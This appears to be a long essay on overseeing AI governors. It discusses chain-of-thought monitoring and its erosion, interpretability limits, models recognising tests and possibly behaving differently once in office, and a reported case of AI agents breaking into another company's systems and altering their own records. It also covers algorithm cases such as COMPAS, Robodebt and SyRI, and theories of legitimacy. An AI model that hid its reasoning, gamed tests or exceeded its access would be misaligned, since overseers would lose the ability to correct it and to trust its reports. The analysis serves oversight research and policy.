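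Checking systems would help less if they shared faults. Suppose three systems each miss 10 percent of a governor's wrongful decisions. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same decision only one time in 1,000. But if half of each system's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, at least 5 percent of the wrongful decisions escape detection, at least 50 times as many. Adding a fourth system with the same blind spot would not reduce that 5 percent. Kim and colleagues found that different models share many errors, so the concern is realistic.

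Disagreement between systems is still useful because it helps people find what to check. A judge with no training in engineering can often decide between two expert witnesses, since each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Two AI systems might likewise argue about the river authority's order until the dispute came down to a single claim that people could check, such as how much snow lay in the mountains in March. The method fails if the dispute never reduces to anything a person can check, or if both systems make the same mistake and so don't disagree about it.

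Under a related proposal, human overseers would use an AI assistant that they already have good reason to trust. The assistant could be less capable than the governor, as long as it was good at noticing when something looks wrong. Suppose a governor makes 100,000 decisions a month, 200 of them wrongful, and staff have time to read 500. Picking files at random, they would find one wrongful decision on average. If the assistant picked the 500 files it found most suspicious, and 120 of those contained wrongful decisions, staff could find all 120.

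Overseers can test an assistant like this by planting errors in the files and counting how many it flags. But they can plant only errors that people know how to make, and a governor far more capable than the assistant might make other kinds or learn which ones the assistant misses. Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors partly succeeded in overseeing stronger models. This supports using assistants where the capability gap is small, but only weakly supports relying on them where it is enormous, unless overseers can build a chain of assistants, each only slightly more capable than the last, and test each one.

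### Measurable results and rival systems

Overseers could also judge a governor's results and ignore its reasoning. People can score a weather forecast the next day without understanding how the forecaster produced it. Rost suggests confining a superintelligent governor to fields where people can judge its results this way, because its reasons would be difficult to follow.

Results are harder to judge when the governor influences the measurements. An agency might measure wrongful refusals by counting successful appeals, and a system could lower that number by writing letters that discourage people from appealing. It could do this without intending to if its training rewarded a low count. The agency could prevent this by having an independent auditor choose refused claims at random and decide them again. Rost worries that a superintelligent governor could anticipate any measure its overseers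 chose, and that only the governor might understand how well the measure reflected what people cared about. This is hard to believe for pensions, since the overseers know that they want eligible people paid, but it is much more plausible for a broad goal such as regional stability.

Outcome measures are less useful for rare disasters. Suppose the river authority's policies raise the chance of a catastrophic dam failure from 1 to 2 percent a year. The chance of 30 years without a failure would fall only from about 74 to 55 percent, so the countries would learn very little from three quiet decades about whether they were in greater danger. Outcome measures work best where results come quickly, in large numbers and from a source the governor does not control. Pension decisions meet these conditions far better than the prevention of wars or pandemics.

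Making the governor easy to replace would restore the threat of removal without requiring anyone to understand it. An agency could run a second company's system on the same claims, without letting it decide any of them, and hand over the work if the first system failed. In the benefits example, few people would be left waiting if the second system could take over within a day. The agency would have to own the data, pay both companies and make sure neither could block the transfer.

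But someone still has to decide when to switch. If overseers could not judge either system, they might dismiss a good governor after an unlucky drought, as voters sometimes seem to do with politicians. A rival competing for the job would also have a strong incentive to impress the overseers, which it might do without governing well. And if both systems learned from similar data, the replacement might have the same fault. People can test present systems on thousands of old cases, so for those systems these are manageable procurement problems. If nobody could assess a governor's work, replacement would achieve little more than fixed terms would.

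### What tools can reveal about why a model acted

Whether a governor's reasoning is merely opaque depends partly on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted its effort towards safety work likely to produce benefits within about 18 months, after a complete explanation proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

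Translating a model's internal activity into words has proved easier. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A language model represents information as long lists of numbers called activations. One copy of the model learns to turn a list into text, and a second copy learns to recover the numbers from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the text has to carry information about what the model was computing.

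That training doesn't explicitly reward the text for being true or even readable, but the researchers found that the text became more informative as training went on. When they used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model seemed to treat a situation as a test without saying so, and they confirmed these findings by other means.

However, an explanation can sound right and still be meaningless. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that appeared to respond to human emotions. They had tested so many small regions that some appeared to respond by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations for networks whose numbers are random and so reflect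 no learning. They recommend testing each explanation against definite alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

In the widow's case, an auditor could use such a tool to find leads. If it suggested that the system had taken cardiac arrest to be the only cause of death, a replay could confirm or refute this. Lindsey's team already bases some of Anthropic's monitors on tools that read internal activity, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

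These tools are also better at finding a fault than at ruling one out. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, as being optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment (aims in a model that its developers did not intend), "but failure to do so tells us little". A forum could therefore suspend an AI governor because of a bad reading, but should not appoint one because of a clean reading. Nanda doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, though he thinks the tools are worth having for the systems that come before it.

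### Written reasoning and its causes

Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is in ordinary language, so overseers can search it for signs that a model intends to do wrong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several organisations, called this a promising way to oversee AI but warned that it missed some misbehaviour and might not last.

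Monitoring a model's written reasoning has since become less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has also found what it describes as a mental workspace inside Claude, which holds thoughts that do not appear in the model's output.

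Models are hard to monitor partly because of how they are designed. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets it reason outside the usual written chain of thought. *當思考鏈拒絕被閱讀 AI推理追蹤的審計危機與可控性焦慮* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, says the technique repeats a calculation inside the model to improve results and cut costs. It also describes an experimental system that reportedly makes reasoning about three times cheaper by not writing it out as text. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to build models that are harder to monitor.

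An AI's written reasoning can also fail to show why it made a decision. As 張 reports, researchers found in July 2026 that leading models could reason usefully while writing meaningless filler, which raised their accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. Another result suggests that misconduct leaves a trace in the written reasoning only if it takes substantial computation. If that holds generally, an auditor might catch an AI official working out a complicated fraud but miss one that marked down claimants with foreign surnames, since that takes little computation. Replay would be a better test for ordinary prejudice than reading the reasoning.

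Even a complete written record may be hard to understand. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI*, reports that Bronson Schoen, who reads models' reasoning for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that some models used words such as "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" far more often than people do. Schoen estimated that the words had roughly their usual English meaning about a third of the time, and that nobody could tell what they meant the rest of the time.

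Schoen's explanation is that nothing in training pushes the reasoning towards standard English, so the models develop a shorthand, much as people do in private notes. Overseers have the text and cannot follow it, but this differs from Rost's incomprehensibility because shorthand does not put the thought itself beyond human understanding. Researchers may learn to decode it. A developer could also train a model to write more clearly, but clearer text is not necessarily more honest. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

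### What outside reviewers can establish

Some of the present difficulty comes from opacity due to trade secrets, which Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes from opacity due to a model's complexity. A legislature can do little about complexity, but it can make disclosure a condition of any government contract.

Recent work by METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI, illustrates both kinds. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently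 ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers' judgement supports a limited version of Rost's objection. If overseers consider a system safe mainly because it is weak, they lose that assurance as it gets stronger and will need better evidence by then.

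With present systems, overseers who have independent evidence can still judge a developer's claims despite weaknesses in what it discloses. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It found the company's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation supported it.

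Secrecy can remove that advantage. Anthropic showed METR confidential evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers could not check them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, was more open. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the exceptions it noted.

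Overseers may also lose access to the model itself. After AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers in July 2026, outside investigators had to rely largely on the agents' own written record, some of which the agents had altered. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the investigators could not question the main model involved. Without access to the model, replay is impossible, however good the tools are. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that developers must not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. A government could apply that principle as a customer by refusing to give binding powers to any model that its auditors cannot load and rerun.

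### Tests that a model recognises

Models often suspect that they are being tested, which weakens any rule that an AI governor must pass tests before it receives power. A model might obey the law whenever it suspects a test and behave differently once it governs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models suspect tests more often than the company believes.

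The danger comes from a model that can tell tests from real work. If a model only suspects it is being tested, that does not necessarily mean it is hiding anything. People also behave better when an inspector is watching, and a model that thought every situation might be a test would have reason to behave well all the time.

An examiner who finds no unlawful decisions in 30,000 test cases can normally rule out a rate of one in 10,000. But if the system recognised nine-tenths of the cases as tests and would have obeyed the law in those regardless, only the other 3,000 provided any evidence, and they rule out only a rate of one in 1,000. The examiner would not usually know how many cases the system had recognised. If it had recognised all of them, the result would be no evidence of how it would behave in office.

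Audits before release still catch some faults. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that the company can detect a model trained to sabotage it overtly. A model that hid its aims would be harder to detect. Tools that read a model's internal activity might reveal when it suspects a test, so the examiner would at least know which results to discount.

A pension agency has a simpler remedy, because it can try out a new system on real files alongside its staff without telling the system whether its decisions count. Since the files are real, the system would have little basis for guessing. This is much harder to arrange for the powers that worry people most. An examiner cannot stage a convincing coup, or order an AI commander to attack the opposition in circumstances identical to those of a real attack. Advance proof is therefore less reliable for rare orders that could do irreversible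 harm than for routine decisions, so a government has a reason to require a human signature on those orders even if the system has passed every test.

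## Whether strict rules for government algorithms have been enforced

Overseers can lose control of a decision-maker that isn't superintelligent. For years, governments have used software simple enough for a competent clerk to follow. Laws already required fair procedures, but they often took years to have any effect.

### A secret sentencing score

In 2013 a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. He denied prosecutors' accusation that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but pleaded guilty to fleeing police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, had rated him high risk. Loomis could see his score but not how the program had reached it, because its developer, Northpointe, treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret.

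Loomis relied on the constitutional right to due process, which entitles defendants to a sentence based on accurate information. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), almost three years after the sentence, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check the facts that went into the score, and that the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. The court said judges must not treat a score as decisive, and it required written warnings that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned its fairness to minorities. It did not make Northpointe disclose anything, and it sanctioned nobody. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

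Such a warning gives judges a reason to doubt every score but doesn't help them tell which ones are wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that her court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had questioned the lawyers about it and got few answers, then refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

Outsiders learned more by studying the results. ProPublica used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that among people who did not reoffend, the program had labelled about 45 percent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true if the groups reoffend at different rates. In 2018, Julia Dressel and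 Hany Farid showed that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. The secrecy protected a commercial product, and there is little sign that people would have struggled to understand it.

### Robodebt

From 2016, Australia's national welfare agency used a scheme called Robodebt to find people it might have overpaid. By law, benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the program divided annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. The program would record her as having earned A$500 a fortnight while claiming. She would then have to find old payslips to prove otherwise, or repay money she did not owe.

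Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow this. Anyone with a debt could appeal to a tribunal, and in 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, began ruling that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The agency complied in those cases and did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, and they set no binding precedent, so the agency could keep sending the same letters to other people. When Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency cut her debt to zero, leaving the court little to decide. The agency conceded only that November, after Deanna Amato had also sued.

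The Federal Court later recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

A royal commission, which can compel witnesses and documents, made the legal advice public. In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". A public service inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had left. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate, but reversed that decision in 2025 after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest.

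An auditor able to rerun Robodebt's decisions would have found the fault within a day, but the government's own lawyers had already told it about the problem. The people who kept the scheme going were also capable of shame and fear for their careers, which an AI governor may not be, but those feelings did not stop them.

### Making secrecy count against the state

A Dutch court took nearly the opposite approach to Wisconsin's. Dutch agencies could combine data on taxes, benefits, housing and debts in a system called SyRI, which flagged people as possible fraudsters. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued in 2018, relying on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

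In February 2020, after almost two years, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the convention. The judges could not check whether the intrusion was justified or whether the system discriminated without seeing the model, and they held this against the state. The ruling made the law unenforceable, and the government did not appeal. The court did not penalise any official. The government still had not disclosed the model, so people whom SyRI had flagged couldn't find out why.

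Italian courts have applied transparency rules to government algorithms. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used a program to assign thousands of teachers to posts. The program sent some to distant provinces even though there were vacancies closer to home. A teachers' union requested the source code under Italy's law on access to public documents, and in 2017 a court in Rome ordered the ministry to hand it over. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled that people must be able to know the rule an algorithm applies and that judges must be able to review it in full. In another case that December, it held that companies supplying software used to exercise public power accept the transparency this use requires.

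That last ruling rejects the trade-secret argument that defeated Loomis. When nobody could explain a decision, the defendant lost in Wisconsin, but the state lost in The Hague and Rome, so the Dutch and Italian governments had a reason either to explain their systems or to stop using them.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has come closer than any other country to giving an AI system high office. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, which began as an assistant on the country's online services portal, as a minister that would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree left Diella off the list of ministers. Instead, the decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural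 persons.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, almost 13 months after the first decree. According to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court said that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, responsibility or accountability. But it found no ground to review the decrees, because they affected only the prime minister and set no general rule, the members of parliament were not a party to any dispute between branches of the state, and there was no office-holder whose appointment the court could check.

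The court published its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that in them, the court describes Diella as a program without legal capacity, used to process procurement data. Since Diella is not legally a minister, the rules on ministers' eligibility and conflicting roles do not apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

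The ruling makes clear that Rama is responsible for Diella and that officials remain responsible for the contracts they award. However, it also lets a government get publicity from an AI minister without any of the checks that apply to a real minister.

There is no public evidence that Diella has made any decisions for anyone to sign. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, February 2026) still described it as a chatbot. In a statement published by the Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government promises that humans will keep making procurement decisions, and Rama says that work on a new electronic procurement system is only about to start. In the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, likewise describes AI in procurement as a target for the following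 autumn.

Rama's plans for Diella go well beyond a chatbot. It would gather each company's records from more than 40 public registers and supervise technical specifications, spending limits and bid evaluation. Even if an official signed the contract, Diella could largely determine who won by shaping the specification and evaluating the bids.

In December 2025 a special court placed senior officials of the agency that runs Diella under precautionary measures, including house arrest, during an investigation into alleged irregularities in public tenders. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that prosecutors were still investigating the agency in September. The allegations are about people, and nobody has suggested that the software rigged a tender. But an incorruptible program would do little good if corrupt officials could choose its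 data and instructions.

In a separate case, Bisha is seeking €1 million from defendants that include the government, the agency, a private company and Rama. She says she agreed to lend her face and voice for one year to a portal assistant, not to a minister. The government says her claim has no basis. Unlike the prisoner harmed by the AI warden, she could easily identify someone to sue, because the law on personal data applies to whoever uses a person's image.

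### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone further than Albania or Wisconsin by writing a stricter standard for machines into law. Its AI Act treats many public uses as high-risk, including systems that decide who gets benefits, assess evidence for the police or help judges apply the law. Developers of these systems must manage their risks, test their accuracy, document how they work and build them to keep logs. Public agencies that use them must assign competent people to oversee them, keep the logs for at least six months, assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and register the systems in an EU database. Most of these requirements don't apply to a clerk deciding a pension claim.

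Almost none of this binds anyone yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the delay covers the sections that define high-risk systems and set the duties of developers and users. Other parts of the Act already apply. The transparency duties kept their original date, according to the law firm Cobalt, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* lists two new prohibitions that started this month.

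| Rule | Start date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | In force |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Bans on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | In force |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those deciding benefits | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
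| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2028 | Postponed from 2027 |

The EU AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for banned practices, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. The maximum for breaching the Act's high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 percent. These fines mainly threaten companies. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined, and when a government fines an agency, the money comes from taxpayers, as it does when a city pays for police misconduct.

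Supporters of the delay argued that it would reduce burdens on business. Mills reports a European Commission estimate that compliance will add €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each system for certain high-risk uses. For a benefits system that decides a million claims, even the higher figure is about four cents a claim. A small town with a few hundred cases would find the expense much harder to justify. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but dismisses the changes as "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly extended deadlines.

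Suppose the widow lives in the EU and a program has refused her pension. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, describes two rights she might use. The AI Act gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the agency. That right is not in the postponed sections, but it depends on their definition of a high-risk system, so she may not be able to use it before December 2027. The GDPR, the EU's older data protection law, already entitles her to meaningful information about the logic of a decision, but only if it was based solely on automated processing.

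Douglas doubts that either right can work for complex models, because explainers such as LIME only approximate their reasoning. Douglas would therefore allow full automation only with models simple enough to trace. That limit is too strict for the widow's claim, because rerunning the model with the correct cause of death could give her a reliable answer if the law gave an auditor access.

### Registers and audits

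Public registers are cheaper and less intrusive than audits, yet agencies have been slow to fill them in. The British government made its algorithm register compulsory for central departments in February 2024. In November 2024, the Guardian reported that no department had registered a system since the requirement began. Departments then published a batch of records, bringing the register to 33 by January 2025, which the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee considered far too few. Departments have added more since, but the requirement is a policy, not a statute, and they face no penalty for ignoring it.

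Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an annual bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants, with penalties for violations. In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices.

The low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit might have no such tool, believe its tool falls outside the law, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell these possibilities apart.

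The city relied heavily on complaints, but applicants could hardly complain if nobody told them that a program had screened them. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

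The law covers hiring, mostly by private employers, but a legislature could easily make the same mistake with its own agencies. If an agency can decide that its system only "assists" staff, it can avoid the rules without breaking them. A register would be more useful if every agency had to file an entry, and those that claimed to have no such system had to sign a statement saying so. An auditor could then check whether the statement was true.

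### The human reviewer

Most laws on government algorithms rely on a person to check the result. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded from research on how people work with algorithms that reviewers cannot do what the policies expect. They often defer to bad advice, and their overrides are often wrong. Green worries that the promise of a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems and for vendors to avoid blame.

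Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. It would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task, then produce evidence that its reviewers can oversee the algorithm as planned, and then submit both the justification and the evidence to public, democratic review. Planting errors would test human reviewers as well as it tests an AI assistant. If the reviewers missed most of the errors, the agency could not honestly call their checks a safeguard.

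The GDPR can also encourage nominal human review. Its strongest protections cover only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an agency has an incentive to have an official click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Even a conscientious reviewer can run out of time. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that AI can multiply decisions at almost no cost, while a proper review still needs a person's attention. The essay's example is Cigna, an American health insurer whose doctors reportedly rejected claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Robodebt similarly increased the number of reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

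The essay proposes measuring an institution's "accountability elasticity", which is how much its capacity to explain, stop and correct decisions grows as the number of decisions grows. For example, if an agency's staff spend 20 minutes on each proposed refusal, and refusals increase a hundredfold while the number of staff doubles, the time available for each refusal falls to 24 seconds.

Some kinds of checking do not have this problem. An auditor can rule out a given error rate with the same size of random sample even if the agency decides a hundred times as many cases. Correction can also happen in bulk, as when the Australian government cancelled hundreds of thousands of debts. But the capacity to hear individual people whose cases do not fit the pattern has to grow with the number of decisions. An agency that cannot afford to hear them should limit how many adverse decisions its system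 makes.

Michael Santoro, a management professor, thinks more reviewers would not solve the problem, because they see results only after somebody has chosen the system's goals, data and tradeoffs. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls reliance on later review the "oversight fallacy". Santoro would have public authorities set limits in advance on what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone and when it must pause. Vendors would have to show that their systems respect these limits before winning a contract.

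Robodebt supports this argument. A reviewer checking the arithmetic in each letter would have found that the program divided correctly by 26. The unlawful step was officials' decision to divide at all, made before the first letter went out. However, limits set in advance would not have helped if those officials had been free to ignore them, as they ignored the legal advice.

A reviewer who cannot prevent errors may still take the blame for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how attention fell on the human operators after accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, even though confusing controls and poor design had left them with little understanding of what was happening.

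In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But they also found that Uber's software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings, and that the company's safety procedures were inadequate. Uber had also given one person the dull job of watching a machine that usually worked, which people are known to do badly.

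An official who has 24 seconds to review each pension refusal would be in a similar position. If refusing the widow's pension caused a scandal, the agency could blame the official who signed her file. A fairer rule would hold reviewers responsible only for errors they had the time, information and authority to stop, and hold the head of the agency responsible for giving them all three.

### Technology or resistance to scrutiny

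In these cases, resistance to scrutiny did far more to defeat the rules than complexity did.

| System | What outsiders needed to know | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | The weight of each factor | The developer's trade secret, which the court accepted |
| Robodebt | That averaging did not prove a debt | Officials who disregarded legal advice and tribunal rulings |
| SyRI | The risk model and its indicators | The government's refusal to disclose them |
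| Italian school postings | The rules in the source code | The ministry's refusal, until a court overruled it |

Automation still made the damage worse. Robodebt could not have reached hundreds of thousands of people so quickly if staff had needed to investigate each case. A program can also make an unlawful choice look like a neutral calculation.

These cases are a biased sample, because systems that work well, or whose agencies cooperate with auditors, rarely end up in court, so we can't use them to estimate how often rules for government algorithms fail. They also don't show whether overseers could control a governor whose reasoning they couldn't follow. But they suggest that an agency with a more complex model would have a better excuse for not explaining itself, and that a court as accommodating as Wisconsin's might accept it.

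The rules that worked best did not depend on the agency's goodwill. The Dutch and Italian judges could refuse to give legal effect to a system that the state would not explain, whereas the British register relied on departments to report their own systems. Cancelling an unexplained refusal would only reopen the widow's claim, which the agency could then leave open for months. A legislature could instead require the agency to start paying her if it had not properly explained its decision within, say, 30 days. Some people would receive money they were not entitled to, but the agency could avoid that cost by explaining its decisions on time.

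## The objection that accountability would not entitle an AI to govern

A retired judge could set up a table in a park to decide her neighbours' disputes. She could hear both sides, publish her reasons, let anyone read her notes and promise to leave if the neighbours voted her out. She would be more accountable than many courts, but nobody would have to obey her. An AI governor may likewise be accountable without being entitled to obedience. An agency could log, test and correct the AI perfectly and still be unable to tell a citizen why the AI should be deciding anything.

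That citizen is asking about legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind other people and to enforce them. The philosophers David Estlund, John Rawls and Philip Pettit each give a reason why good decisions are not enough for legitimacy. Most of what they say about human rulers also applies to AI, although Rost argues that such theories assume governors and the governed have comparable minds.

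### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund answers the old argument that the wise should rule. He accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dentist may be right that a stranger's tooth has to come out, but that does not entitle the dentist to pull it.

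Estlund thinks power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Superior wisdom seldom provides one, because reasonable people disagree about who is wise. Giving educated people more votes fails for a similar reason. They may know more, but they may also share an unidentified bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good.

Sætra (2020) argues in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* that several objections to rule by experts apply less to computers than to people, but notes that human bias often reappears in algorithms. Estlund's worry about unidentified bias is harder to dismiss, because an auditor replaying old files would not know to test for it.

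A strict accountability standard that included a real power of removal would meet much of Estlund's objection, because he does not object to experts who work for a democracy. A central banker is chosen for expertise, but the right to set interest rates comes from the legislature that created the post. An AI governor could hold office on the same terms. A pension agency could tell a widow claiming a pension that parliament voted to let the system decide claims and that the next parliament can vote to stop it. The agency could not truthfully say this if the system controlled its own mandate or if no parliament could in practice dismiss it.

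A supporter of AI government might use another of Estlund's arguments to justify it without a vote. In his example, a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help the wounded after a plane crash, and he refuses. Estlund argues that the passenger still has to obey, because it was wrong of him to refuse. If an AI could end a pandemic months sooner than any government, refusing to follow it might be wrong too. But the flight attendant's authority ends with the rescue, so an emergency would not be enough to justify an AI running a health ministry for ten years.

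### Reasons citizens can accept

Rawls starts from the fact that free people will always disagree about religion and how to live. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argues that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse as free and equal people. Officials who decide on those essentials, or on basic justice, owe citizens what he calls public reasons, which draw on shared political values, common sense and uncontroversial science. For example, a judge should not cite scripture as the reason for upholding a law, since citizens of other faiths cannot be expected to accept that reason.

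Most pension decisions would not need a public reason of their own, as long as the law behind them met Rawls's standard, but an AI that decided who could vote or which protests to ban would need one for every decision. An official could not justify those decisions just by saying that the system had worked out what was best. The system's record of accurate forecasts might count as uncontroversial science on a question such as whether a bridge would hold a crowd, but no such record can settle how much disorder citizens should put up with for the sake of free speech.

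The philosopher John Danaher has argued that rule by algorithm, or "algocracy", is illegitimate because people cannot understand its decisions. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. If so, the farmers whom the river authority ordered to leave fields unplanted need not understand every step of its reasoning, but they should still get whatever reasons and hearing they are owed.

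A legislature could therefore meet much of Rawls's demand by denying legal force to any important decision that lacks an adequate public reason. Rawls also expected officials to be sincere about their reasons. It may make no sense to ask whether an AI is sincere, but an auditor can replay the case to see whether the stated reason affected the decision. The power to remove a governor helps less, because dismissing it does not supply the reasons it failed to give.

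Rawls also saw public reason as something citizens owe one another, and an AI is not a fellow citizen. Mathias Risse makes a related point in a chapter of Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues' *Current and Future Approaches to AI Governance* (2022). He thinks democracy is valuable in itself because it gives each participant at least some ownership of what a society does and leads many of them to see one another as responsible agents. An AI governor cannot take part in that, however good its records are. Citizens could still take part by debating the AI's principles and voting on its mandate, but they would lose something if they had no other part in politics.

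### The kindly master

Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) considers a slave whose kind master never beats him and lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree, Pettit argues, because the master could change his mind at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. Pettit calls this domination, and it requires only that the master have the power to interfere.

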